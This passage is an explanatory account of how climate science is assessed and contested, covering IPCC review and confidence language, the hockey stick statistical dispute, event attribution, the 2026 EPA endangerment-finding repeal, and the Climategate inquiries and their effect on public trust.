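The IPCC does no research of its own. Its member governments agree on an outline for each report. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau then nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a spread of regions and scientific views. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 unpaid authors.

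The draft then goes through three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments together, and then by governments alone, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The 2021 report received more than 78,000 comments, and review editors checked that its authors had answered them. For the next physical science report, the first round ran from 10 August to 2 October 2026, and any expert could register, according to the IPCC (2026).

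Authors state how sure they are in fixed terms, so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. They are supposed to give a probability only when both are strong enough. In 2001 they judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. They judged this very likely in 2007, and in 2013 they judged it extremely likely (at least 95%) that human influence was the main cause.

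This is close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists, but it works less well if readers misunderstand the probabilities. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpret the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, so they take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it does.

Government delegates approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, with the authors in the room. They can have a sentence reworded, moved or deleted, and one government that keeps objecting can hold up a paragraph for hours. Delegates cannot add a claim that the chapters don't support, and the authors can reject wording they consider wrong. The chapters do not go through line-by-line approval.

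Governments can make the summary less informative much more easily than they can make it false. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation in 2014, complained that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary text on his subject by removing whatever made any one government uncomfortable. His chapter kept the material, but far fewer ministers read the chapters than the summary. In return for letting governments approve every line of the summary, the IPCC gets the kind of legitimacy that helped the international ozone assessment.

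Governments also control the timetable. Work on the current round of reports began in July 2023, but talks on when to publish its three main volumes ended in deadlock in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok, according to Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*. Some countries want the next report before a UN summit in 2028 that will review progress on cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and India want it in 2029, according to diplomats cited in AFP's *France condemns effort to delay major IPCC climate report*. A delay would make the report much less useful to negotiators at the summit without changing any of its findings.

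### Does the IPCC exaggerate?

The panel's most embarrassing mistake was in its 2007 report on the effects of climate change. The chapter on Asia stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly that fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview with one glaciologist. Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors left it in.

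In late 2009, an Indian government paper disputed the IPCC's view of the Himalayan glaciers, and the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". In January 2010, the IPCC withdrew its claim that the glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. That date had never appeared in the summary for policymakers. A later regional assessment projected that a third of the region's glacier ice would disappear by 2100 even if the world limited warming to 1.5°C, so the danger was real, but the IPCC chapter had dated the glaciers' disappearance centuries too early.

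The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall, but it wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt with serious objections, and clearer rules for sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It also criticised the 2007 report for expressing high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be proved wrong. The IPCC adopted most of the recommendations, including its first conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

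A Dutch government agency checked the same report's regional conclusions in 2010 and found several more errors, none of which undermined the main conclusions. More importantly, it found that the summaries focused on harmful effects without making clear that the authors had chosen this focus. The choice is defensible in a report about risk, but a reader could easily mistake the summaries for a balanced account.

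Climate researchers have disputed how to describe RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 and the world warms by more than 4°C. The scenario requires coal use to rise about fivefold this century. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers called it "business as usual". In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, because coal use had levelled off and existing policies put the world on course for roughly 3°C of warming.

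Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. This match is weak support for the scenario, because emission scenarios, like those of World3, hardly differ in their early years. Better reasons to run the scenario are that strong warming makes effects easier to detect in a model, and that natural feedbacks might produce the same warming from lower emissions. These reasons don't justify presenting its results as the expected future.

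In 2021 the IPCC judged emissions that high to be unlikely. Yet Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and persistent critic of the high-emissions scenario, found that it and its successor made up about 40% of the scenario mentions in that year's physical science report. The panel's headline projections are less open to the charge of exaggeration, because they show five scenarios side by side. The exaggeration was mainly in the studies that the IPCC assessed and in news stories about them.

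### Or is it too cautious?

In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues made the opposite charge, that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and they fear being accused of alarmism. Sea level was one of their best examples. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because nobody could model it well. The report disclosed this omission, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. The next report raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres. Arctic sea ice had also been shrinking much faster than the average climate model predicted.

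Brysse and colleagues show that scientists underestimated several important changes, but their explanation, that scientists shy away from dramatic findings, is harder to test. A panel that omits what it can't calculate will produce low numbers even if none of its members fear drama. Global temperature projections also don't fit the pattern of underestimation. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate was closer to 0.2°C, largely because greenhouse gases increased less than the IPCC had assumed. Hausfather and colleagues later checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 14 were consistent with the warming that followed, after allowing for actual emissions.

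Neither charge holds for the IPCC as a whole. Its temperature projections have been about right, but it has underestimated ice loss. Its worst overstatement came in a chapter on regional effects, where evidence was thin and the authors relied on a campaign group.

### Research made for courts and central banks

Some climate researchers openly start from a practical use. In 2003, as floodwater approached his kitchen door, the Oxford physicist Myles Allen wrote an article in *Nature* asking whether anyone would ever be able to sue for damage to the climate. Answering that question requires estimating how much warming contributed to a particular flood or heatwave, which is the purpose of event attribution.

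Researchers first define the event, such as three days above a certain temperature in a certain region. They use weather records and climate models to estimate its yearly probability in today's climate, *p*₁, and in a climate without human-caused warming, *p*₀. The ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ is how many times more likely warming has made the event. The share of today's risk due to warming is

1 − *p*₀/*p*₁.

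How much of an extreme event scientists attribute to warming depends heavily on the question they ask, so lawyers on opposite sides of a case could each quote a correct number. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one team concluded that it was mainly natural, while another estimated an 80% chance that the temperature record would not have been broken without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that the two results were compatible. Warming had added only a little to the temperature, but it had made a heatwave that severe about three times as likely, so about two-thirds of the risk was due to warming.

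Otto co-founded World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes within days or weeks, while an event is still news and before the individual study has been peer reviewed. About a week after the extreme heat in western North America in June 2021, it reported that such temperatures would have been virtually impossible without human-caused warming. Its method has been peer reviewed, and it publishes results that don't help the case for cutting emissions. In 2021 it found that climate change had played little part in a drought in Madagascar that UN officials had blamed on climate change. This is good evidence that an openly stated policy aim doesn't have to determine a group's findings, although the group does choose which disasters to study.

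A study of economic damage had a worse outcome. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in *Nature* that past emissions had committed the world to a 19% loss of income by mid-century, compared with a world without further warming. They put the cost at $38 trillion a year. Within seven months the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, was using the study in the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk.

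In August 2025 three other researchers showed that the results depended on faulty economic data from Uzbekistan. When they removed that country, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. A second critique found that the study had understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as independent. Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed their method, which gave a loss of 17% by mid-century, with a range of 6 to 31% instead of the original 11 to 29%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

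The critics could find the fault because the data were public, and the correction changed the central estimate for mid-century only slightly. But including Uzbekistan should not nearly triple a global estimate, and the corrected version reached the original result partly because the authors changed their methods after seeing the problem. The central banks were wrong to rely so heavily on one new study. In 2022 the IPCC had reviewed the whole literature on global economic damage and declined to give a range because the estimates differed too much.

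### The American endangerment finding

American law ties science to policy much more closely than the IPCC does. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and told the EPA to decide on scientific grounds whether they were dangerous. In December 2009 the agency found that six of them, including carbon dioxide, threatened public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" created a legal duty to regulate, though it set no limits itself. Limits followed for cars in 2010 and for power plants in 2015 (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). Because these limits depended on the finding, anyone who wanted to end them had a reason to attack it.

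In spring 2025 Chris Wright, President Trump's energy secretary, recruited five researchers known for disputing mainstream climate science. In a department email on 19 April, an official told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and that the EPA wanted the Energy Department's name on the document. Five days later an official promised news of a "rushed" deadline from the EPA. The Environmental Defense Fund published the emails in *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026). The fund was suing over the group, so its selection of emails is partisan, but it quotes the officials directly.

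The group's 141-page report came out in July, together with the EPA's proposal to repeal the finding. *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA* (Chemnick, 2025) counted 28 references to the report in the proposal. The EPA relied on the report to argue that the 2009 assumptions had been "unduly pessimistic" and had neglected the benefits of warming. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal. In September the National Academies concluded that the harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

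The Academies' report was policy-motivated too, because they timed it to influence the decision. Its conclusion deserves more weight because it agrees with several decades of other assessments, whereas the EPA barely explained why it preferred one review by five people. Unlike Wright's group, the Academies also have a formal role under the Clean Air Act.

A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to meet openly, keep public records and have a fair balance of members. On 30 January 2026, federal judge William Young declared that Wright's group was such a committee and that the Energy Department had violated the law. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had broken that law, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025). Young ruled on how the department set up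 and ran the group, not on whether its report was right about the climate, so the case against the five researchers' conclusions has to come from other scientists. Judge Osteen faulted the EPA's passive-smoking report partly on similar grounds, yet its main conclusion has held up.

### Repeal without the science

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, along with all greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. In a footnote to the final rule, the agency wrote that it did not rely on the five researchers' report for "any aspect of this final action". It argued that the relevant part of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that such a major policy needs clearer permission from Congress. It also argued that regulation was futile, because eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature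 by less than the margin of error. The futility argument relies on climate modelling that opponents say the EPA did after the public comment period had closed.

The lawyers had good reasons to leave out the scientific dispute. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* (2026) suggests that the EPA thought its scientific claims would be vulnerable in court. Even a win on the science might not have lasted. Tom Lorenzen, a lawyer whom Chemnick interviewed, pointed out that judges who deferred to this administration's experts would also have to defer to the next one's, and a Democratic president could then restore the finding. But if the Supreme Court agrees that the Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, later administrations cannot regulate them under it unless Congress passes a new law.

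The repeal therefore ended the policy built on the 2009 scientific conclusion without overturning the conclusion itself. A government that accepts a finding can still decide that it has no power to act, or that acting would achieve too little. The evidence had grown stronger since 2009, so better evidence could not have prevented the repeal. Federal limits on vehicle emissions had lasted nearly 16 years and three changes of president, long enough to count as durable policy, but they depended on a disputed reading of a 1970 law that never mentions global warming as a reason to regulate cars.

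Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, and 24 states followed in March. The repeal took effect on 20 April. Some challengers asked the court to suspend it. Others asked for time so that the EPA could reconsider its modelling, a request the agency opposed. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) lists filings up to 11 August but no decision on whether the repeal was lawful. In Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a guest author who supports the repeal complained that the court had not set a schedule for the main arguments.

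The EPA has continued without waiting for the court. On 14 September it repealed most of the 2024 limits on power plants and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026). The effect on emissions may be smaller than either side suggests. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that American emissions would still fall without the federal rules because wind, solar and gas are replacing coal. By 2035 they would be 26–35% below their 2005 level, compared with 32–44% with the rules.

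The repeal may also expose oil companies to more lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked one type of climate suit on the grounds that regulating emissions was the EPA's job. The city of Boulder, Colorado, is seeking billions of dollars from fossil fuel companies under state law, and the Supreme Court scheduled arguments in the case for October 2026. The Justice Department has sided with the companies and argues that the EPA is the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. Chemnick (2026) explains in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* that this argument is hard to reconcile with the EPA's claim that it has no authority over those gases. If the justices let the suit continue, Boulder will have to show how much of its damage the companies caused, the question Allen asked in 2003.

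## Was the hockey stick graph sound?

The most disputed graph the IPCC has published shows Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years. They fall slightly for nine centuries and then rise sharply in the twentieth, forming the shaft and blade of a hockey stick. The graph came from two papers by Michael Mann and two colleagues. Their statistical method had flaws, and the critics were right about the most famous one. The main conclusion, that the late twentieth century was unusually warm, has still held up in later work with more data and other methods. But in 2001 the IPCC presented the graph with more confidence than the evidence then justified.

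### From tree rings to temperatures

Widespread thermometer records go back only about 150 years. For earlier periods, researchers use proxies, natural records that vary with temperature. Trees near their cold limit grow wider or denser rings in warm summers. The mix of oxygen isotopes in a layer of glacier ice depends partly on how cold the air was when the snow fell, and the chemistry of coral skeletons varies with sea temperature.

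The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) describes the usual procedure. Researchers divide the years with thermometer records into two periods. They use one to fit a statistical relationship between the proxies and the measured temperatures. They then use that relationship to "predict" the withheld temperatures of the other period, and compare the predictions with the thermometer readings. If the match is good enough, they apply the same relationship to proxies from before thermometers existed. This assumes that trees responded to temperature in 1200 as they did in 1950, which nobody can check directly.

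### The 1998 and 1999 papers

*Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries* (Mann, Bradley and Hughes, 1998) calibrated its proxies on the years 1902 to 1980 and tested them on 1854 to 1901. It used 112 series going back to 1820, including some long thermometer records, but only 22 going back to 1400. It concluded that 1990, 1995 and 1997 were the three warmest years since 1400.

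*Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium* (1999) extended the curve to the year 1000 with just 12 series. Without one of these, the main pattern in a group of North American tree rings, the method could not reproduce even the temperatures of the calibration years. Mann and colleagues reported this and subtitled the paper "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations". The band of two standard errors they drew around the curve was much wider before 1600, and they wrote that the average temperatures of the eleventh and twelfth centuries were within one standard error of the twentieth century's. But they concluded that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year.

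The claim about 1998 was the weakest in the paper. Thermometer readings put that year 0.78°C above the 1902–80 average, while proxies put 1249, the warmest year before the twentieth century, 0.27°C above it. Reconstructions from proxies tend to understate how much past temperatures varied. In ordinary regression, a reconstruction that explains 39% of the variation in temperature, as this one did in its calibration years, varies only √0.39 ≈ 0.62 times as much as the real temperatures. Mann used a different method, but when Hans von Storch and Eduardo Zorita tested it on a simulated climate whose true temperatures they knew, it also understated the variation. The temperature in 1249 or some other medieval year may therefore have been much closer to that of 1998 than the graph suggests.

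The error band is also easy to misread. A 95% band applies to each year separately, so over a thousand years about 50 of the true temperatures should lie outside it even if the band is right. The National Research Council pointed out that identifying the highest value in the whole series requires wider limits.

### How the IPCC displayed it

The IPCC put the graph in the summary for policymakers of its 2001 report. The graph showed the uncertainty band in grey, and the IPCC warned in the caption that the uncertainties grew further back in time. In the same caption, it repeated that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year. It did not mention that the reconstruction of the earliest centuries depended on one tree-ring pattern.

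The full report set Mann's curve beside two others, but the summary showed only his. Mann was also a lead author of the chapter it came from. In the synthesis volume of *Climate Change 2001* (2001), the IPCC joined the curve to thermometer records and then to projections up to 2100. The curve covered only the Northern Hemisphere, while the thermometer records and projections covered the globe. A minister looking at that page would see a thousand years of fairly stable temperatures followed by a steep rise, and would probably not think about how few trees the estimates for the stable period relied on.

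### The off-centre step

Stephen McIntyre, who worked in the Canadian mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick published the best-known criticism. Mann's team had condensed dozens of North American tree-ring series into a few principal components, which are weighted combinations that capture as much of the series' variation as possible. Before doing this, researchers normally measure each series from its own long-term average. Mann's team used each series' 1902–80 average instead and did not mention this in the 1998 paper.

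Suppose a series has *N* yearly values *x* with mean *m* and variance *s*². Measured from a point a distance *d* away from the mean, its sum of squares is

Σ(*x* − *m* − *d*)² = *N*(*s*² + *d*²).

If the twentieth-century average equals the long-term average, *d* is zero and the sum is *Ns*². If a series has a recent upturn that puts the twentieth century one standard deviation above the rest, then *s* = *d* = 1 and the sum is 2*N* instead of *N*. The series counts double, although its real variance is no larger. The leading component is the combination with the largest sum of squares, so it favours series that bend in the twentieth century. (A downturn counts double too, but the next step of the method can turn it the other way up.)

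*Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2005) tested this on 10,000 sets of 70 randomly generated tree-ring series with no underlying trend. With the off-centre step, the leading component had a hockey stick shape more than 99% of the time, compared with 15.3% without it. In the real data, 15 bristlecone and foxtail pine sites out of 70 accounted for 93% of the variance of the leading component. With ordinary centring, the pines' pattern became the fourth component and explained less than 8% of the variance in the network.

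This is a serious error, but Mann's method then converted the principal components into temperatures by fitting them to the thermometer record. That fit depends on how well a pattern matches temperature, not on its rank. If a researcher keeps enough components, the pines' pattern is still among them and can still shape the result. Mann made this reply in *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005), a post on the blog RealClimate. The reply is correct, but it makes the result depend on how many components the researcher keeps, another judgement that most readers never see.

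Other scientists confirmed the error but disputed its importance. Huybers (2005), in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*, found that the off-centre step had given the 15 pine sites about twice the variance of the other series, as the formula would suggest. He also found the opposite bias in McIntyre and McKitrick's own calculation, which centred the series but did not put them on a common scale. On McIntyre and McKitrick's index of how far the twentieth century stands out, Mann's leading component scored 1.6, theirs 0.3 and one from a standard calculation 0.8. A plain average of the 70 series hardly changed however he prepared them. Von Storch and Zorita (2005), who had already criticised Mann's method for understating past temperature swings, tested the off-centre step in a climate simulation and found that it made little difference to the final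 reconstruction.

### Did it pass its own test?

McIntyre and McKitrick also argued that the fifteenth-century part of the reconstruction had failed the test on withheld years. Mann's team had scored it by

*RE* = 1 − (squared errors of the reconstruction) / (squared errors of always guessing the calibration average),

so that anything above zero beats the guess. They reported a score of 0.51. McIntyre and McKitrick calculated that random noise would exceed 0.59 one time in a hundred, so 0.51 was not significant at that level. Huybers found that they had left out a step that scales the noise to match the thermometer record. With that step restored, the threshold fell back to about zero, as Mann's team had said.

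Their other evidence was harder to answer. When they reran the method, it captured the difference in average temperature between the late nineteenth century and the twentieth, but its predictions explained only about 2% of the year-to-year variation within the withheld years. This does not refute a claim about centuries, but it makes the reconstruction a very poor basis for naming the warmest year.

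### Two reviews for Congress

In 2006 two groups reported to the US House of Representatives. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the science committee, had asked the National Research Council for a study, and the council appointed a panel of twelve under the climate scientist Gerald North. The National Research Council panel gave different answers for different periods:

| Claim | Panel's judgement |
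|---|---|
| The last few decades of the twentieth century were the warmest in 400 years | High level of confidence |
| They were the warmest in 1,000 years | "Plausible" |
| The 1990s were the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, in 1,000 years | Even less confidence |
| Any statement about average temperatures before about 900 | Very little confidence |

The panel reproduced the off-centre effect in its own simulation and advised against the method. But it found that the method did not unduly influence the result, because reconstructions without principal components looked much the same. It also concluded that researchers, including Mann's team, had underestimated their uncertainties. The third row of the table is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's caption, which had called the same claim "likely".

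North wrote in the preface that the graph was not "a clinching argument" for human-caused warming. Other evidence supports that conclusion. A warm eleventh century would not show that today's warming is natural, and large natural swings in the past might even mean that the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases.

Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the energy committee, had asked the statistician Edward Wegman to review the statistics. Wegman, Scott and Said agreed with McIntyre and McKitrick that the off-centre step produced hockey sticks. They also argued that researchers in the field worked together too closely to review each other's papers independently. They did not rerun the reconstruction with correct centring to see how much it changed, which was the most important question. At the hearings in July, published as *Questions Surrounding the 'Hockey Stick' Temperature Studies*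 (2006), North said that his panel did not disagree with Wegman's criticism of the statistics. His panel had also examined how the error affected the reconstruction.

Mashey (2010), in *Strange Scholarship in the Wegman Report*, accused Wegman's team of copying text in their report and wrote that one of Barton's staff had supplied much of their source material. Mashey is openly hostile, and a campaign site hosts his work. But in 2011 a statistics journal retracted a paper that Wegman and colleagues had based on the report's analysis of research networks, because it contained copied text. In 2012 Wegman's university found misconduct in that paper, but not in the report to Congress. None of this affects the arithmetic of the off-centre step, which others had confirmed.

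### The pines, and trees that missed the warming

The choice of trees was a bigger problem than the centring. The pine sites are high in the mountains of the western United States, and at some of them the trees' growth had increased by more than local warming could explain. Donald Graybill, who had collected the samples, and Sherwood Idso suggested in 1993 that extra carbon dioxide was fertilising the trees. If so, Mann's method would have treated growth caused by carbon dioxide as evidence of warmth. Mann and colleagues knew of this possibility in 1999. They compared the pines with trees at the northern edge of the North American forest, found that the growth of the two groups had matched until about 1800, and subtracted the later difference. The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that the northern trees' growth accurately reflected temperature.

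North's panel advised researchers not to use "strip-bark" trees, which have lost much of their bark, and this advice covered the bristlecones. On his blog, Climate Audit (2006), McIntyre added that even Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, who had largely defended Mann's work, agreed that without these pines the 1998 method gave no meaningful result for the earliest period. This is his best argument. It means that Mann's data could not rule out with much confidence that the Middle Ages were warmer than today, though it doesn't show that they were.

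Later fieldwork supported temperature as the cause of the pines' growth. In 2009 Matthew Salzer, Malcolm Hughes and colleagues reported that the recent surge in growth was confined to trees near the upper tree line. Trees lower down the same mountains are exposed to the same carbon dioxide, so fertilisation doesn't easily explain the difference. Hughes had a stake in the answer because he co-authored the original graph, but other researchers can repeat the comparison.

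Trees at many far northern sites have the opposite problem. Their wood density followed temperature until about 1960, then failed to rise as temperatures did. If wood density doesn't reflect recent warmth, it might not have reflected medieval warmth either. The National Research Council panel noted that this "divergence" seemed to be confined to the twentieth century and to places north of 55°N, which suggests a modern cause, though nobody had established one. Only two of the twelve series in the 1999 paper were density records from the far north, so the problem affects Mann's graph less than the pines do.

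It affects the IPCC's presentation more. In its 2001 chapter, the IPCC compared several reconstructions, including one by Keith Briffa based on wood density. It ended Briffa's line at about 1960, leaving out the years in which the line fell. The IPCC mentioned in the text that such trees had changed their response to temperature, but readers who looked only at the graph would have seen better agreement than there was. Emails leaked in 2009 made this kind of omission notorious.

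### What later reconstructions found

In 2005 Anders Moberg and colleagues used tree rings only for short-term changes and relied on lake sediments and other proxies for long-term ones. Their reconstructed temperatures varied about twice as much as Mann's, so the hockey stick's shaft was probably too straight. They still found no earlier period warmer than the years after 1990.

The statisticians Blakeley McShane and Abraham Wyner were more sceptical. In *A Statistical Analysis of Multiple Temperature Proxies* (2011), they produced a curve similar to earlier ones but with much wider uncertainty ranges. They put the probability that 1997–2006 was the warmest decade in a thousand years at 80%, and the probability that 1998 was the warmest year at 36%. By their estimates, the IPCC's "likely" (at least 66%) would have fitted a claim about the decade but not one about the year.

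The IPCC had already become more careful. In 2007, it compared a range of reconstructions in *The Last 2,000 Years* and made its main claim about 50-year periods, concluding that the second half of the twentieth century was likely the warmest such period in the Northern Hemisphere for at least 1,300 years.

The most thorough comparison of methods came from PAGES 2k, an international group that studies the climate of the past 2,000 years. In 2019 the group applied seven statistical methods to the same worldwide collection of proxies. All seven gave similar histories, and the fastest warming over periods of 20 years or more came in the second half of the twentieth century. This agreement is evidence against the claim that one odd statistical step created the blade, although a fault in the shared proxies could still affect all seven results.

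In 2021 the IPCC put a new version of the graph, based on this work, in its summary for policymakers. It reported with high confidence that the world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period for at least 2,000 years. It had only medium confidence that 2011–2020 was warmer than the last long warm period, about 6,500 years ago. Researchers still disagree about how large the slow natural swings were and about temperatures in the first millennium.

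Continued warming has made the comparison with the past much easier, since every year from 2014 to 2025 was warmer than 1998. In 2024 Jan Esper and colleagues reported that the summer of 2023 in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics was more than half a degree above the 95% range of natural variation over 2,000 years. That margin is far wider than the one Mann had in 1999, but it doesn't prove that he was right about 1998. Nobody knows whether that year was warmer than every year of the Middle Ages.

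## What did Climategate and the attacks on climate scientists do to trust?

In November 2009 somebody copied more than 1,000 emails, along with data and computer code, from a backup server at the University of East Anglia and put them online. Police never identified the thief. The university's Climatic Research Unit keeps one of the main records of global temperature. Its director, Phil Jones, had exchanged many of the emails with Michael Mann and other IPCC authors. Inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty but found that they had been too secretive. The affair probably cost climate scientists some trust, mostly among people who were already inclined to doubt them. Public belief in global warming had started to fall months before the emails were released.

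### What the emails contained

In the most quoted email, from November 1999, Jones told Mann and two colleagues that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in Keith Briffa's wood-density record, which had stopped following temperature around 1960. Many readers took it to mean a fall in global temperature, though 1998 had just been the warmest year on record. Jones was drawing a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. He replaced the last decades of Briffa's curve with thermometer readings and smoothed over the join, so that the curve seemed to run unbroken to the present.

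*'Climategate' inquiry mostly vindicates scientists* (Satter, 2010) reported that an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, rejected the charge that scientists had faked temperatures but called the graph "misleading". Both judgements seem right, the second because the join in the graph hid a known weakness in the tree-ring evidence.

In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to redefine what counted as peer-reviewed literature. The IPCC did discuss one of the papers, by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, but dismissed it. Jones may have been joking about the definition, but he was a lead author of the relevant chapter and should not have made up his mind so early.

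The hardest email to defend dates from May 2008. A critic had used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to ask for correspondence about the 2007 IPCC report. Jones asked Mann to delete his emails with Briffa about the report and to get another scientist, Eugene Wahl, to do the same. Wahl later said he had deleted the emails after Mann forwarded him Jones's message without comment. Jones's defenders point out that critics sent the unit about 60 information requests in a single week, but those requests came in July 2009, more than a year after he asked for the deletions.

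### The inquiries

| Inquiry | Who set it up | What it covered | Honesty | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee, March 2010 | The MPs themselves | Access to data, information requests | Jones's scientific reputation intact | Criticised a culture of withholding data; blamed mainly the university |
| Oxburgh panel, April 2010 | University of East Anglia, consulting the Royal Society | Eleven of the unit's papers | No deliberate malpractice | Wanted better records and more help from statisticians |
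| Muir Russell, July 2010 | University of East Anglia | Emails, data, peer review, information requests | Honesty "not in doubt" | "Consistent pattern" of too little openness |
| Penn State, 2010 | Mann's university | Four allegations against Mann | No misconduct | Called it careless to share colleagues' unpublished papers without permission |
| Commerce Department inspector general, February 2011 | Inspector general, at Senator James Inhofe's request | NOAA's part in the emails | No evidence that NOAA manipulated data | Faulted NOAA's searches for requested documents |
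| National Science Foundation inspector general, August 2011 | Inspector general | Whether Mann had falsified data | No research misconduct | Noted that Mann's data were still available |

Physics Today's *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty* (2010) quotes Russell's main findings in full. Russell also found nothing in the scientists' behaviour that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions.

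### Were the inquiries too narrow?

The best-known attack on the inquiries is Montford's *The Climategate Inquiries* (2010). Montford had already written a book against the hockey stick graph, and his publisher, the Global Warming Policy Foundation, is a British think tank that campaigns against costly climate policies. He had a policy aim, but he documents his complaints about procedure in detail.

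The Commons committee held one half-day hearing before a general election cut its work short, and only four of its fourteen members attended the meeting that approved the report. The university had assured Parliament that Lord Oxburgh's panel would reassess the unit's science, but it asked him to look only at the scientists' conduct. It also chose the papers he read, and Jones apparently approved the list. Russell's team included a man who had worked at the university for 18 years, and took no oral evidence from critics. Russell missed the session with Jones.

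Russell reported no evidence that Jones had destroyed emails he knew critics were seeking. Montford's most telling criticism is that the panel never asked its witnesses whether anyone had deleted such emails. The university's vice-chancellor announced that the report had "completely exonerated" Jones, although Russell had found that Jones urged colleagues to delete emails. In January 2011 a new Commons committee also criticised Russell for not settling whether emails had been deleted, but it saw no reason to distrust the science.

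None of this shows that the science was wrong, and Montford wrote that his report implied nothing about anyone's guilt or innocence. To test the unit's temperature record, Russell's team downloaded public weather-station data, wrote its own program in less than two days and found much the same warming. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had attacked "hide the decline" in lectures, later built a new record from many more stations, partly with money from a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2011 his group reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to the earlier estimates. Both checks used thermometer data, so they don't excuse the tree-ring graph.

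The National Science Foundation's inspector general partly agreed with critics of Penn State's inquiry, which had not interviewed experts who disputed Mann's work. The inspector general's office then investigated, interviewed critics, and still found no misconduct. The first inquiries could have avoided a lot of trouble by doing the same. The University of East Anglia chose the people who would judge its own staff, so its critics could dismiss even the findings that were correct. The tobacco companies, by contrast, had helped choose Luther Terry's committee, so they could hardly call it biased.

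### What the surveys found

The main American evidence comes from Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*. They surveyed 2,164 adults in autumn 2008 and another 1,001 around the end of 2009, about six weeks after the leak:

| | 2008 | Around New Year 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 71% | 57% |
| It is not happening | 10% | 20% |
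| Human activities are the main cause | 57% | 47% |
| Somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% |
| Trust scientists on global warming | 83% | 74% |

But only 29% of the second group had heard of the emails. Of those, 84% had followed the story at least a little, and 53% of the people who followed it said that it had reduced their trust in climate scientists. Multiplying the three gives the share of all adults who said they had lost trust:

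0.29 × 0.84 × 0.53 ≈ 0.13.

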